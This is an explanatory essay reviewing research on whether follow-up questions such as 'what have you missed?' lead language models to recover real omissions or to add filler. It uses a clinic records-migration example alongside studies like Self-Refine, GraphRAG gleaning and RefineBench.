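# Does asking a language model what it has missed surface real omissions?

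## What counts as an omission, and what counts as filler

People who use a large language model to draft a plan or review a document often ask it a follow-up question, such as "what have you missed?", and developers build the same step into automated pipelines. A follow-up question asks the same model what its answer left out and supplies no new information. The model nearly always returns more items. Researchers disagree about how many of those items a complete answer needed, and nobody can count them without first deciding what "missing" means.

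Suppose that the manager of a small clinic asks a model to plan the clinic's move from one electronic patient-records system to another. The model returns eight steps: explain to staff why the clinic is changing systems, chart how they work now, appoint someone to lead the move, train everybody, copy over names, addresses and appointments, reconnect the laboratory and radiology, pick a launch date, and announce it to patients. It is a decent plan. Staff who had lived through such moves at four US health systems recommended explaining the change and studying existing workflows, according to *Practices Supporting Electronic Health Record Transitions*, and Bates and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, give the connections to laboratory and radiology as one reason why changing vendors is so complicated. The manager then asks what the plan missed, and the model returns six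 more items:

- Compare each patient's medications and allergies in the new system with the old record.
- Bear in mind that nearly all US hospitals now use electronic records.
- Make sure that staff can use the new system before launch.
- Set aside no time for leftover data, because the new system will import everything automatically.
- Rebuild the clinic's customised workflows in the new system before launch.
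- Match the diagnosis names in the old system to those in the new one.

The medication and allergy check belongs in the plan. HCMS's *Electronic Health Record (EHR) Transition*, a guide for medical practices, lists medications, immunizations and allergies among the content that must be transferred with near-perfect accuracy, and none of the eight steps covers them. The remark about hospitals is true but wouldn't change what the manager does. The advice that staff should be able to use the system repeats the training step. The promise of automatic import is false. Steven Waldren of the American Academy of Family Physicians told Medical Economics that transferring every piece of data is nearly impossible.

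The remaining two items are harder to classify. Waldren advises practices with their own ways of working to arrange customisation before they switch, but the manager never said whether this clinic works in its own way. If it does, the plan had a gap; otherwise the item is filler, and the model would have done better to ask. On diagnosis names, *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, reports that different systems have different names for anemia. A records specialist could judge whether this clinic's two systems differ enough to mislead a doctor, but a manager probably could not.

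An omission is an item that is absent from the answer, correct, and needed for the task. Filler is an added item that sounds relevant but is wrong, makes no difference to the task, or repeats what the answer already contained. Of the six items added after the clinic's follow-up question, one was clearly an omission, three were filler, and two are impossible to classify from the conversation alone.

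Of the three conditions, absence is the easiest to meet, since any answer leaves out almost everything that is true. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written clinical notes, point out that a concise note may legitimately leave out facts from the consultation. Correctness can often be checked by looking something up. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the missing item was needed, which requires someone to supply a standard.

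### Needed by what standard

One option is to write a reference set beforehand, which is a list of what a complete answer should contain. Assessors at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, adopted a version of this method in 2003. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes and partly automates it. Assessors break a good answer into single facts and mark each as "vital", meaning a good answer must contain it, or merely "okay". Then they check which facts a given answer contains.

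Their worked example is a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. A model's answer contained one of five sample facts from a list that human assessors had edited. That was the only vital fact of the five, so on this sample the answer had gaps but no omissions. Judged against five sample facts from an automatically generated list, the same answer did have an omission. It fully contained two of the facts but lacked a vital one, that African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves.

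Reference sets also have gaps. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes by clinicians against the transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. A model that correctly added one of those facts would get no credit for it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same problem in WordNet, a lexical database that lacks some genuine synonyms, so they treat their precision scores on it as lower bounds. Having experts check the listed items may not reveal such gaps. For *RefineBench*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate, which is good evidence that the items belong on the list but not that the list is complete.

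Another option is to ask specialists about each item directly. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real consultation cases by how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm. Failing to recommend an appropriate action counted as a potential harm, as did recommending an inappropriate one. Specialists can also identify what is missing when others can tell only that something is. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model developer marked an answer about the testing of a microphone array as lacking crucial information. The domain expert could specify that the answer left out the main early test, which produced most of the lessons about the array.

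Judges grade importance inconsistently unless they share a scale. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.177 without a written rubric and 0.662 with one. The pair of models and the set of details also changed, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference, but two clinicians who later used it on separate material matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

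The remaining standard is whether an item affects what someone decides. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, calls an item critical if it changes the decision or protects the user, and optional if it is accurate but safe to drop. In one of Cahyono's examples, a person with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. The answer "under an eave or awning" contains nothing false, but it leaves out the warning about carbon monoxide, which could kill the person who asked.

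*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating grading criteria, applies a practical form of this standard. One of its prompts instructs a reviewing model to find missing components in an answer, but to exclude caveats about facts the user never described, optional advice that leaves the answer unchanged, padding, and details the answer already covers. The first exclusion would rule out the clinic's customised workflows. The prompt also includes a removal test, in which the model takes a supposedly missing item off the list and checks whether the response still answers the user's question correctly. If it does, and the item only concerns something the user did not raise, the model drops the item.

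Applied literally, that test is too strict. It would exclude carbon monoxide and allergies because the generator's owner and the clinic's manager did not raise them, yet these items are the best reason to ask a follow-up question. The test works only if "correctly" includes "safely". Tkachenko and colleagues seem to intend this, since the same prompt lists relevant safety considerations among the things that count as missing. Their distinction between "things that could be added" and "things that should have been there" still holds.

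When the decision rests on a forecast, the effect can be measurable. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question whose answer could change the conclusion and on which the model's own repeated attempts at the problem disagree. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores a proposed sub-question by its value of information, which is how much, on average, learning its answer would reduce uncertainty about the main question. For the question of whether the US will enter a recession, it contrasts asking whether investment in AI data centers will shrink within six months with asking whether the economy will "show signs of weakness". A reader skimming a list would accept either, but the second, like a good deal of filler, is too vague for anyone to settle, so it can hardly move a forecast.

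### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a list matches a reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the list contains. Precision is the share of the list's items that are in the reference set. Suppose a specialist's reference set for the clinic has ten items, including six of the plan's eight original steps but only one of the six additions, the medication and allergy check.

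| | Items | Items on the reference set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8 | 6 | 60% | 75% |
| Six additions alone | 6 | 1 | 10% | 17% |
| Plan with additions | 14 | 7 | 70% | 50% |

The follow-up question raised recall by ten percentage points and cut precision by twenty-five. If the specialist had also included the diagnosis names in the reference set, as an eleventh item, the longer plan would have had 73% recall and 57% precision.

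Adding items to an answer without deleting any can raise recall or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, because the size of the reference set is fixed. Precision is the share of all items in the answer that are needed, so it falls whenever that share is lower among the additions than in the original answer. Here it was 17% among the additions and 75% in the original answer. To keep precision at 75% or better, at least five of the six additions would have had to be in the reference set.

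A rise in recall is therefore weak evidence that a model found its own gaps, because a model could get excellent recall by listing everything in every migration guide. For this reason, Chen and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. It equals twice the number of matching items divided by the total number of items in the answer and the reference set. For the clinic, F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.58.

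F1 doesn't measure whether the manager is worse off, because it gives the allergy check the same weight as a launch date, and few people would accept a missed allergy in exchange for a tidier list. Some evaluations correct for this. Tkachenko and colleagues label criteria Critical, Major or Minor and weight them 5, 3 and 1, and Wu and colleagues weight errors by the severity of the possible harm. Precision has the same problem, because the harmless remark about hospitals and the false promise of automatic import lower it by the same amount.

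### Omissions, false statements and outside help

Omitting something and stating something false are different faults, and an answer can have one without the other. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate correct but incomplete answers from complete but incorrect ones, and connect incompleteness with recall and incorrectness with precision. Medical researchers distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission.

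In medicine, at least, omissions are more common than other errors. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), omission rates exceeded error rates in 29 of 30 models. For decisions during a patient's initial work-up, the omission rate was 33.4% and the error rate was 0.3%. But in staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, GPT-5.1 had a decision-error rate of 29.4%, even though its overall omission rate was low.

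Omissions are also harder for a reader to catch. A person can check a false statement against a source, as Cahyono notes, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to check. A follow-up question is appealing because it at least gives the reader possible omissions to consider, but it may replace an omission with a false statement. The clinic's original plan was incomplete but contained nothing false. A manager who believed the item about automatic import would have a longer plan but no time set aside for the data left behind.

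A model self-corrects without external feedback when it revises an answer using only the task, its own answer and its own critique. External feedback is information about the answer from outside the model, such as a test result, a document, a checklist or a person's comment. Lee and colleagues tested both conditions over five turns. Without external feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points on their checklists. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% when given the checklist items it had failed. A person asking about omissions can easily provide feedback by accident. Unlike "What have you missed?", the question "Have you missed anything about allergies?" tells the model where to look, so most of the credit for the resulting item belongs to the person who asked.

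### Three views and four questions

Lee and colleagues trace the dispute to early 2023 methods by Welleck and colleagues and by Madaan and colleagues, which suggested that models could refine their own answers, and to a 2024 analysis by Huang and colleagues, which suggested that they could not. The optimistic view is that asking a model what it has missed works, because a first answer contains only part of what the model can produce. The sceptical view is that asking fails without outside help, because a model with no new information cannot reliably distinguish a real omission from a plausible extra. A more pragmatic view is that the additions are suggestions, useful to someone able and willing to check them.

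These views differ on four questions. The first is whether the model can identify what it left out. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging whether a proposed item belongs in a set from producing the whole set, and a model might do one well and the other badly. The second is whether it can detect that something is absent. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a version with parts removed, but a follow-up question comes with no original to compare against, and a reviewer that also reports gaps in complete answers hasn't detected an absence. The third is whether the added considerations matter to the decision or only seem to. The fourth is whether the wording of the follow-up question makes a difference, or only new information does.

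## The view that asking again recovers what the first answer left out

A model's first answer often leaves out much of what the model could have listed. In one test from *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), a search system placed 237 correct answer items in the model's prompt, and the model listed 136 of them. For a question about which disease could be the issue, the prompt contained 18 of the 21 diseases in the reference answer, but the model named four. The model was more likely to omit items lower in the prompt. Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model skipped the diseases ranked fourth to sixth and named the seventh.

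Optimists think omissions like these should be recoverable without giving the model anything new, because it already had the information. They also think a second pass starts from a better position, because the model has a finished answer to compare with the task. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (Gero, Singh and colleagues, 2023) builds on the premise that checking an answer is often much easier than generating one.

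The advice has spread beyond research. OpenAI's prompting guide suggested asking a model whether it had missed something in earlier passes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*. The marketing consultant Christopher Penn recommends asking "What, if anything, did I miss?" for competitive analysis and strategic planning. In these cases the model reviews a person's work, and there may be no document to check its answer against.

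### Self-Refine

Much of the later work goes back to *Self-Refine*, a method that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some earlier methods trained a separate model to make corrections, but Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts. The first prompt asks the model for a draft, the second for a critique of the draft, and the third for a revision based on the critique. The model sees its earlier drafts and critiques each time it revises, and stops after at most four rounds.

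In one of their examples, a person mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The critique is that the reply contains no information about the sport or how to play it. The revised reply mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the person has played before.

Across seven tasks, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The task most like a follow-up question required the model to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Averaged over the three models, coverage was 29.0% in the first draft, 40.3% after one round, 46.7% after two and 49.7% after three. Each round added roughly half as much as the one before, and about half the concepts were still missing at the end, although the full list was in the prompt throughout. Coverage is a form of recall, so these figures don't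 measure precision.

Several attempts tend to produce something better than one, so the gains might have had nothing to do with criticism. Madaan and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT write four independent answers, and people still preferred the refined answer to all four. This is good evidence that revision improved the answers in a way that extra attempts did not, at least in the qualities people were judging.

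In mathematics, the method improved no model by more than 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT judged that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Gains exceeded 5% when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation, and attributed nearly all of them to the critique. It put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the model misapplied a good suggestion in only 6%. For these tasks, criticising an answer was harder than revising it. Finding a missing concept is easier, because the model only has to compare its text with a list.

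### Gleaning in GraphRAG

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, built a follow-up question into GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for answering questions about large collections of documents. GraphRAG turns the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities (such as people, places and organisations) and the relationships between them. An entity the model misses at this stage never enters the graph, so the developers had a strong reason to look for omissions.

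The procedure, known as gleaning, works as follows:

1. GraphRAG cuts the documents into chunks and prompts a model to extract the important entities and relationships from each one.
2. It gives the model's list back to the model and asks whether the list includes every entity. A setting called a logit bias, which makes chosen words far more probable, forces the model to answer yes or no.
3. If the model answers that it missed some, GraphRAG adds a message stating that "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction", and the model extracts again.
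4. The cycle can repeat, up to a limit that the developer sets.

The third step always uses the same message. Nobody has counted the missing entities, and there may be only one. The yes-or-no step is meant to protect precision by letting the model stop before it adds anything, but this works only if the model can tell when its list is complete.

Gleaning is now a standard part of GraphRAG. Microsoft describes it as one of the four sections of the default extraction prompt, and the documentation page *Knowledge Graphs* advises one or two passes.

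Edge and colleagues introduced gleaning to address a trade-off in chunk size. Longer chunks require fewer calls to the model, but the model extracts less from them. On a sample from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from chunks of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) as from chunks of 2,400. Edge and colleagues report that gleaning let them use larger chunks without lowering quality or forcing the model to add noise.

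Their measurement doesn't establish that, because it counts every entity reference the model returned, whether or not the reference was correct or useful. Some of the apparent shortfall in long chunks may also come from counting the same entity repeatedly in short ones. GraphRAG extracts from each chunk separately, so a company that appears throughout a 2,400-token passage could count once if the passage is a single chunk and four times if it is split into four.

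An accurate addition may not correct a real omission. Edge and colleagues illustrate extraction with a short text about a chipmaker, NeoChip, whose shares have begun trading on the NewTech Exchange. Their sample output lists NeoChip and its former owner as entities, but not the exchange. A second pass could easily add the exchange, but whether it belongs in the graph depends on what questions people will later use the graph to answer.

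### Later counts

Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, measured gleaning in a newer system of the same kind. On 40 chunks of Wikipedia text, the number of relationships rose from 321 to 450 and entities from 403 to 447, with one extra model call per chunk. Rajah calls this a gain in recall, but there was no reference set to measure recall against. The system stored more items, and the share of them that were correct is unknown.

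The comparison is also confounded because only the run with gleaning merged different names for the same entity, such as "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage". Merging lowers the number of entities, so gleaning may have added more than the 44 implied by the totals. In one chunk, the gleaning pass returned nothing usable and the system skipped the chunk.

Rajah's system filters out vague relationships, pronouns and bare quantities, which should remove some filler. But the filters check an item's form, so false items can still get through. The model in this comparison, Llama-3.3-70B, never marked a relationship as negated, while three other models did so between 7 and 21 times on the same text. Rajah warns that without the marking, "X never met Y" is recorded as the same link as "X worked with Y". Some of the 450 relationships could therefore be the reverse of what the articles said.

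A larger graph isn't necessarily more useful either. *Less is More* (2025) shrank knowledge graphs by merging similar entities. On two of its datasets, systems that used the graphs performed about as well after merging removed up to 70% of the entities. An 11% rise in the number of entities could therefore easily make no difference to the answers. Many of the removed entities were near-duplicates, though, so the result doesn't mean that every graph could shrink this much.

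### When researchers count the wrong additions too

Gero and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared a model's additions with lists that people had compiled. Their method uses one model to extract information from clinical notes in four steps. The model lists items, looks for any it missed, finds a passage in the note to support each item, and removes the items that the passages don't support. In their example, the first step finds a patient's hypertension. The second adds a mass on the right adrenal gland, a real omission from the first list, but also adds liver fibrosis. The third finds the sentence in which the doctor ruled out liver fibrosis, and the fourth removes it from the list.

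They reported the effect of each step on two tasks. In one, GPT-3.5 read snippets averaging 382 characters and listed the medications they mentioned. In the other, GPT-4 read hospital discharge summaries averaging 1,400 words and listed the matching codes from ICD-10, a standard classification of diseases.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Medications: first list | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Medications: after asking what was missing | 94.6% | 88.1% |
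| Medications: after checking and removal | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| ICD-10 codes: first list | 44.8% | 54.4% |
| ICD-10 codes: after asking what was missing | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| ICD-10 codes: after checking and removal | 49.8% | 55.8% |

Asking what was missing lowered the F1 score for medications from 0.929 to 0.913. Suppose the reference set had 1,000 medications. The first list would contain about 999 names, 928 of them correct, and the longer list about 1,074 names, 946 of them correct. Only 18 of the 75 added names, about a quarter, would be correct. For ICD-10 codes, the same calculation gives 82 additions, of which 53, or nearly two-thirds, would be correct. These figures are rough because they treat averages as if they came from one long list. Gero and colleagues also required exact matches, so a correct drug under another name would have counted as an error.

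The most likely reason for the difference is how much the first answers had left out. The first list of medications was already 93% complete, so the model had few real omissions to find and many chances to invent some. The first list of codes was missing more than half of the reference set. The model also searched the long summaries at least five times, continuing until it found nothing new, so the result for codes comes from repeated requests rather than a single follow-up question.

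Checking the additions helped in both tasks. For the codes, the model kept nearly all of its gain in recall. For the medications, recall fell back to where it had started, so on balance the method recovered no missing medications. F1 still rose from 0.929 to 0.935, but only because the final list contained fewer errors than the first.

Another result from Gero and colleagues supports using a separate pass. When they combined the instructions for all four steps into a single prompt, the model did slightly worse than when simply asked for the list. Telling the model at the outset to be complete and check its work was less effective than having it return to a finished list. But a second extraction from scratch might have found some of the same codes without any question about omissions, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of showing the model its first list.

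More recent systems ask the model what it missed while also trying to limit errors. The prompt in *A Dynamic Self-Evolving Extraction System* (2026) includes the model's earlier findings and instructs it to look for relationships it missed, but not to infer facts that the text doesn't state. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026), which extracts lasting facts about a user from long conversations, repeats the extraction to catch both missing and invented information.

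### True additions that readers don't want

Summaries are a harder test of whether an addition was needed, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise 100 news articles with a method called Chain of Density. The prompt tells the model to write a summary, then repeatedly identify one to three missing entities and rewrite the summary at the same length to include them, until it has five versions. It defines a missing entity as one that is relevant to the main story, specific, absent from the previous summary and present in the article.

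The average number of entities rose from 6.4 in the first version to 12.1 in the fifth. Much of the early gain came from the prompt, which tells the model to make the first summary vague and pad it with empty phrases. The second version had 8.7 entities, about the same as the 8.5 in an ordinary GPT-4 summary, so one round of looking for omissions only brought the model up to its usual level. The later rounds are more informative because they raised the count beyond that level.

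Four of the researchers chose their favourite of the five versions for each article. The second version received the most votes, 30.8%, and the fifth received 15.5%. Yet 61% of the votes went to the third, fourth or fifth version, so they often wanted more than an ordinary summary contained. Their choices agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. GPT-4 rated all five versions as almost perfectly faithful to the articles, which suggests that the later additions were unpopular for reasons other than accuracy.

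One of the unpopular revisions concerned a cyberattack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde. The new version added that the network reached 260 million homes and had a partnership with the Wallonia-Brussels Federation. Both details came from the article, but neither helps a reader understand the attack. The length limit also forced the model to compress its sentences to make room, and Adams and colleagues attribute part of the dislike to awkward phrasing. A list of additions with no length limit would avoid that problem, but it would still include irrelevant details such as the number of homes the network reached.

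### How much newer models leave out

The models in these experiments date mostly from 2023 and 2024. A better first answer leaves less for a follow-up question to recover. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) compared newer models on their first extraction. GPT-5.4 returned the most relationships per chunk and scored highest for accuracy, comprehensiveness and relevance. If that pattern is general, a follow-up question to a current model may have few omissions left to find and a greater risk of producing filler, more like Gero and colleagues' medication task than their coding task.

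Some recent models include too much in their first answer rather than too little. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) found this when it tested models on extracting hacking groups and software vulnerabilities from security reports. Only 6.0% of the vulnerabilities DeepSeek-V4-Flash listed matched the reference set. Limiting the list to three raised that to 38.1%. The researchers attributed the errors to a difference in scope between the model's answers and the reference set. Asking this model what it had missed would probably have made its answers worse.

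But first answers are still sometimes incomplete, as the 101 missing items in *Is GraphRAG Needed?* show. Whether a second request is worthwhile seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the age of the model, and the person asking usually doesn't know how complete the first answer was.

### Questions with no source text

Asking again gave its best results on tasks where the prompt contained the source, whether a list of concepts, a clinical note or a news article. A source text makes it easy to check whether an addition is new and correct, but not whether it was needed, as the partnership with the Wallonia-Brussels Federation shows. A reference set determined which ICD-10 codes were needed, but GraphRAG's users have nothing comparable.

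The clinic manager from the earlier example has no source text. Gero and colleagues' method could delete liver fibrosis because a sentence in the note contradicted it. Nothing in the manager's conversation contradicts the claim that the new system will import everything automatically, so the same check could not remove that claim. If the manager pasted in a list of every field in the old records system, finding the allergies would become an extraction task, which a model would probably do well, but the manager would then be supplying new information.

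Self-Refine offers the best evidence that the optimistic view extends to open questions. In dialogue, where no source text determines the right reply, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the table-tennis critique identified something missing. But the score measured which reply evaluators preferred, and they can prefer a fuller reply even if they didn't need what it added. The prompt also gave the model worked examples of good critiques, which provide much more guidance than "what have you missed?"

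A model's training presumably covered a great deal about moving patient records, so a defender of asking again could argue that it serves as the source text. This is plausible and would explain where the medication and allergy check came from. But the false claim about automatic import also came from training, and the manager can't look up the relevant passage there as a doctor can in a note.

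## The view that models cannot find their own gaps without outside help

Even if a model's training can work as a source text, it produced both the first answer and the model's criticism of it, so sceptics doubt that a second look adds much. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer first. They concluded that the models of the time mostly could not correct their own reasoning, and that some reported successes had depended on help from the researchers.

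The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly concludes from dozens of later papers that a cycle of criticism and revision is only as good as the feedback it uses.

### Hidden help in the early experiments

In some early experiments, researchers checked a model's answer against the correct one and stopped the revisions once they matched, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains from this procedure, then withheld the correct answers and let the models decide whether to keep their answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

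| | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

All six gains became losses. Some of the losses are small, such as GPT-3.5's loss of one answer out of 100 on HotpotQA. But its drop on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute it to wrong options that look somewhat relevant and a review prompt that pushes the model to choose a different one. Asking a model what it has missed may produce filler in much the same way, since the model is prompted for something new and can easily find plausible extras.

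Extra attempts can help by themselves, so Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's answers, with an equal number of independent answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares feedback with unguided retries for the same reason. For the clinic's plan, the fair comparison would be to ask the original question several times and merge the answers. If the merged plan included the medication and allergy check as often as a plan with a follow-up question did, the follow-up question would have no advantage over extra attempts.

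One experiment by Huang and colleagues bears directly on omissions. They noticed that the first prompt in Self-Refine's writing task did not clearly tell the model to include all the given concepts. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts in its first draft and 61.1% after self-correction. When they added a sentence asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction reduced that to 75.1%.

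For this task, a clearer first request recovered more omissions than several rounds of revision. This isn't a general rule, because Gero and colleagues got slightly worse results when they put all their instructions for extracting clinical information into one prompt. A clearer request is also of limited use to the clinic manager, who can ask for a complete plan but can't list what it should contain.

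### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model could fail to correct itself because it can't find the mistake or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, each labelled with the location of its first mistake. One of the mistakes was an omission, in which the model left out "hypochlorite" while sorting four words.

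Finding such mistakes doesn't require expertise, since people without any labelled four of the five tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 52.9% of the time. It was checking another model's work, so bias toward its own answers can't explain the failure.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step until it produced something different, then finish the solution from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, while rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected between 5% and 22%. Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but "can correct them" overstates the result, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

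### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and often check and revise it along the way. Some of the self-correction that researchers used to prompt for now happens before the model answers, which leaves less for a separate request to improve.

The best recent reply to the sceptics is *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Unaided revision improved the average result across models on every benchmark. The largest gains came on a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying every condition in a formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the puzzle rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from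 97% to 100%.

Gains were smaller where answers were harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer from wrong to right on 10.6% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%. On another benchmark, revision helped more on subtasks with verifiable answers, and helped little or not at all on subtasks such as recommending films. Deciding what a plan should have included seems more like recommending a film than satisfying a formula, because no fixed rule determines the answer.

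Stav and colleagues also report that in the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. No other model did this. The researchers didn't compare revision with several independent attempts, so some of the gains they report may come from the extra computation.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found less reason for optimism among 29 models with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang shows why a good first answer makes revision riskier. The change in accuracy is:

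(share of first answers that were wrong × share of those that revision corrects) − (share that were right × share of those that revision spoils)

Take Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft reasoning model, which got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at the first attempt. Revision corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of its 1,220 right ones. It repaired 27% of the errors and damaged only 2.5% of the correct answers, yet the model finished four answers worse off. (A limit on length had cut off much of its reasoning, so it might do better without one.)

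Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5. They sampled several answers to each question and had the model criticise them before choosing a final one. Criticism helped when few of the sampled answers were right, and for hard questions more of them could be right before the benefit disappeared. In one version of the experiment, it disappeared at about 20% right for easy questions and about 50% for hard ones. This fits Gero and colleagues' finding that asking what was missing worked better for incomplete lists of disease codes than for nearly complete lists of medications.

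Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a 2026 study by another researcher named Li found that weaker models correct a higher proportion of their own errors than stronger ones do. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that after a second pass, GPT-5.2's score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 96.8% to 96.4%. Those drops are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that the second pass did harm and better evidence that it brought no real gain.

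All these experiments involve replacing an answer rather than adding to it. When a model revises a correct sum, it can replace the right answer with a wrong one. A follow-up question normally leaves the first answer standing, so the clinic manager can't lose the training step by asking what else the plan needs. The risk is that the model will add filler. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning and allow that self-correction may improve other qualities of an answer, such as style or safety.

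### RefineBench

Lee and colleagues built RefineBench partly to test revision beyond mathematics and code. It contains 1,000 problems from 11 domains, including essay questions from the California bar exam and from South Korean university entrance tests, though mathematics and statistics still make up nearly half of the problems. Each problem has a checklist averaging about ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the checklist, and its grades matched people's judgments 90% of the time.

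In the unaided condition, a model answers and then has up to four chances to revise. It is told to keep refining unless there is absolutely nothing left to refine, and it gets no hint about what kinds of gap to look for. This is close to asking "what have you missed?", although the model has to produce a better answer, not a list of omissions.

Lee and colleagues compared this with two kinds of help. In the guided condition, they told the model which checklist items its last answer had failed. In the other, they showed it the whole checklist without saying which items it had failed. The main score is the percentage of answers that satisfy every item.

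| | First answer | Unaided | Shown the whole checklist | Told which items it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not reported | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not reported | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 percentage points without help. Most of the larger ones improved greatly with guidance, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% after one round.

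Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better answers when it reasoned for longer, but it gained no more from revising them. DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer. In later turns, it mostly checked its existing solution for consistency and rarely tried a different approach, which is a poor way to find omissions.

### What the checklist supplied

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make improvements but struggle to identify which ones an answer needs. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest, more specifically, that it could find most of its own gaps once it knew what its answer would be graded on. Telling it which checklist items it had failed raised its score by 63.4 points more than unaided revision did, and showing it the checklist alone accounted for 44.5 of those points.

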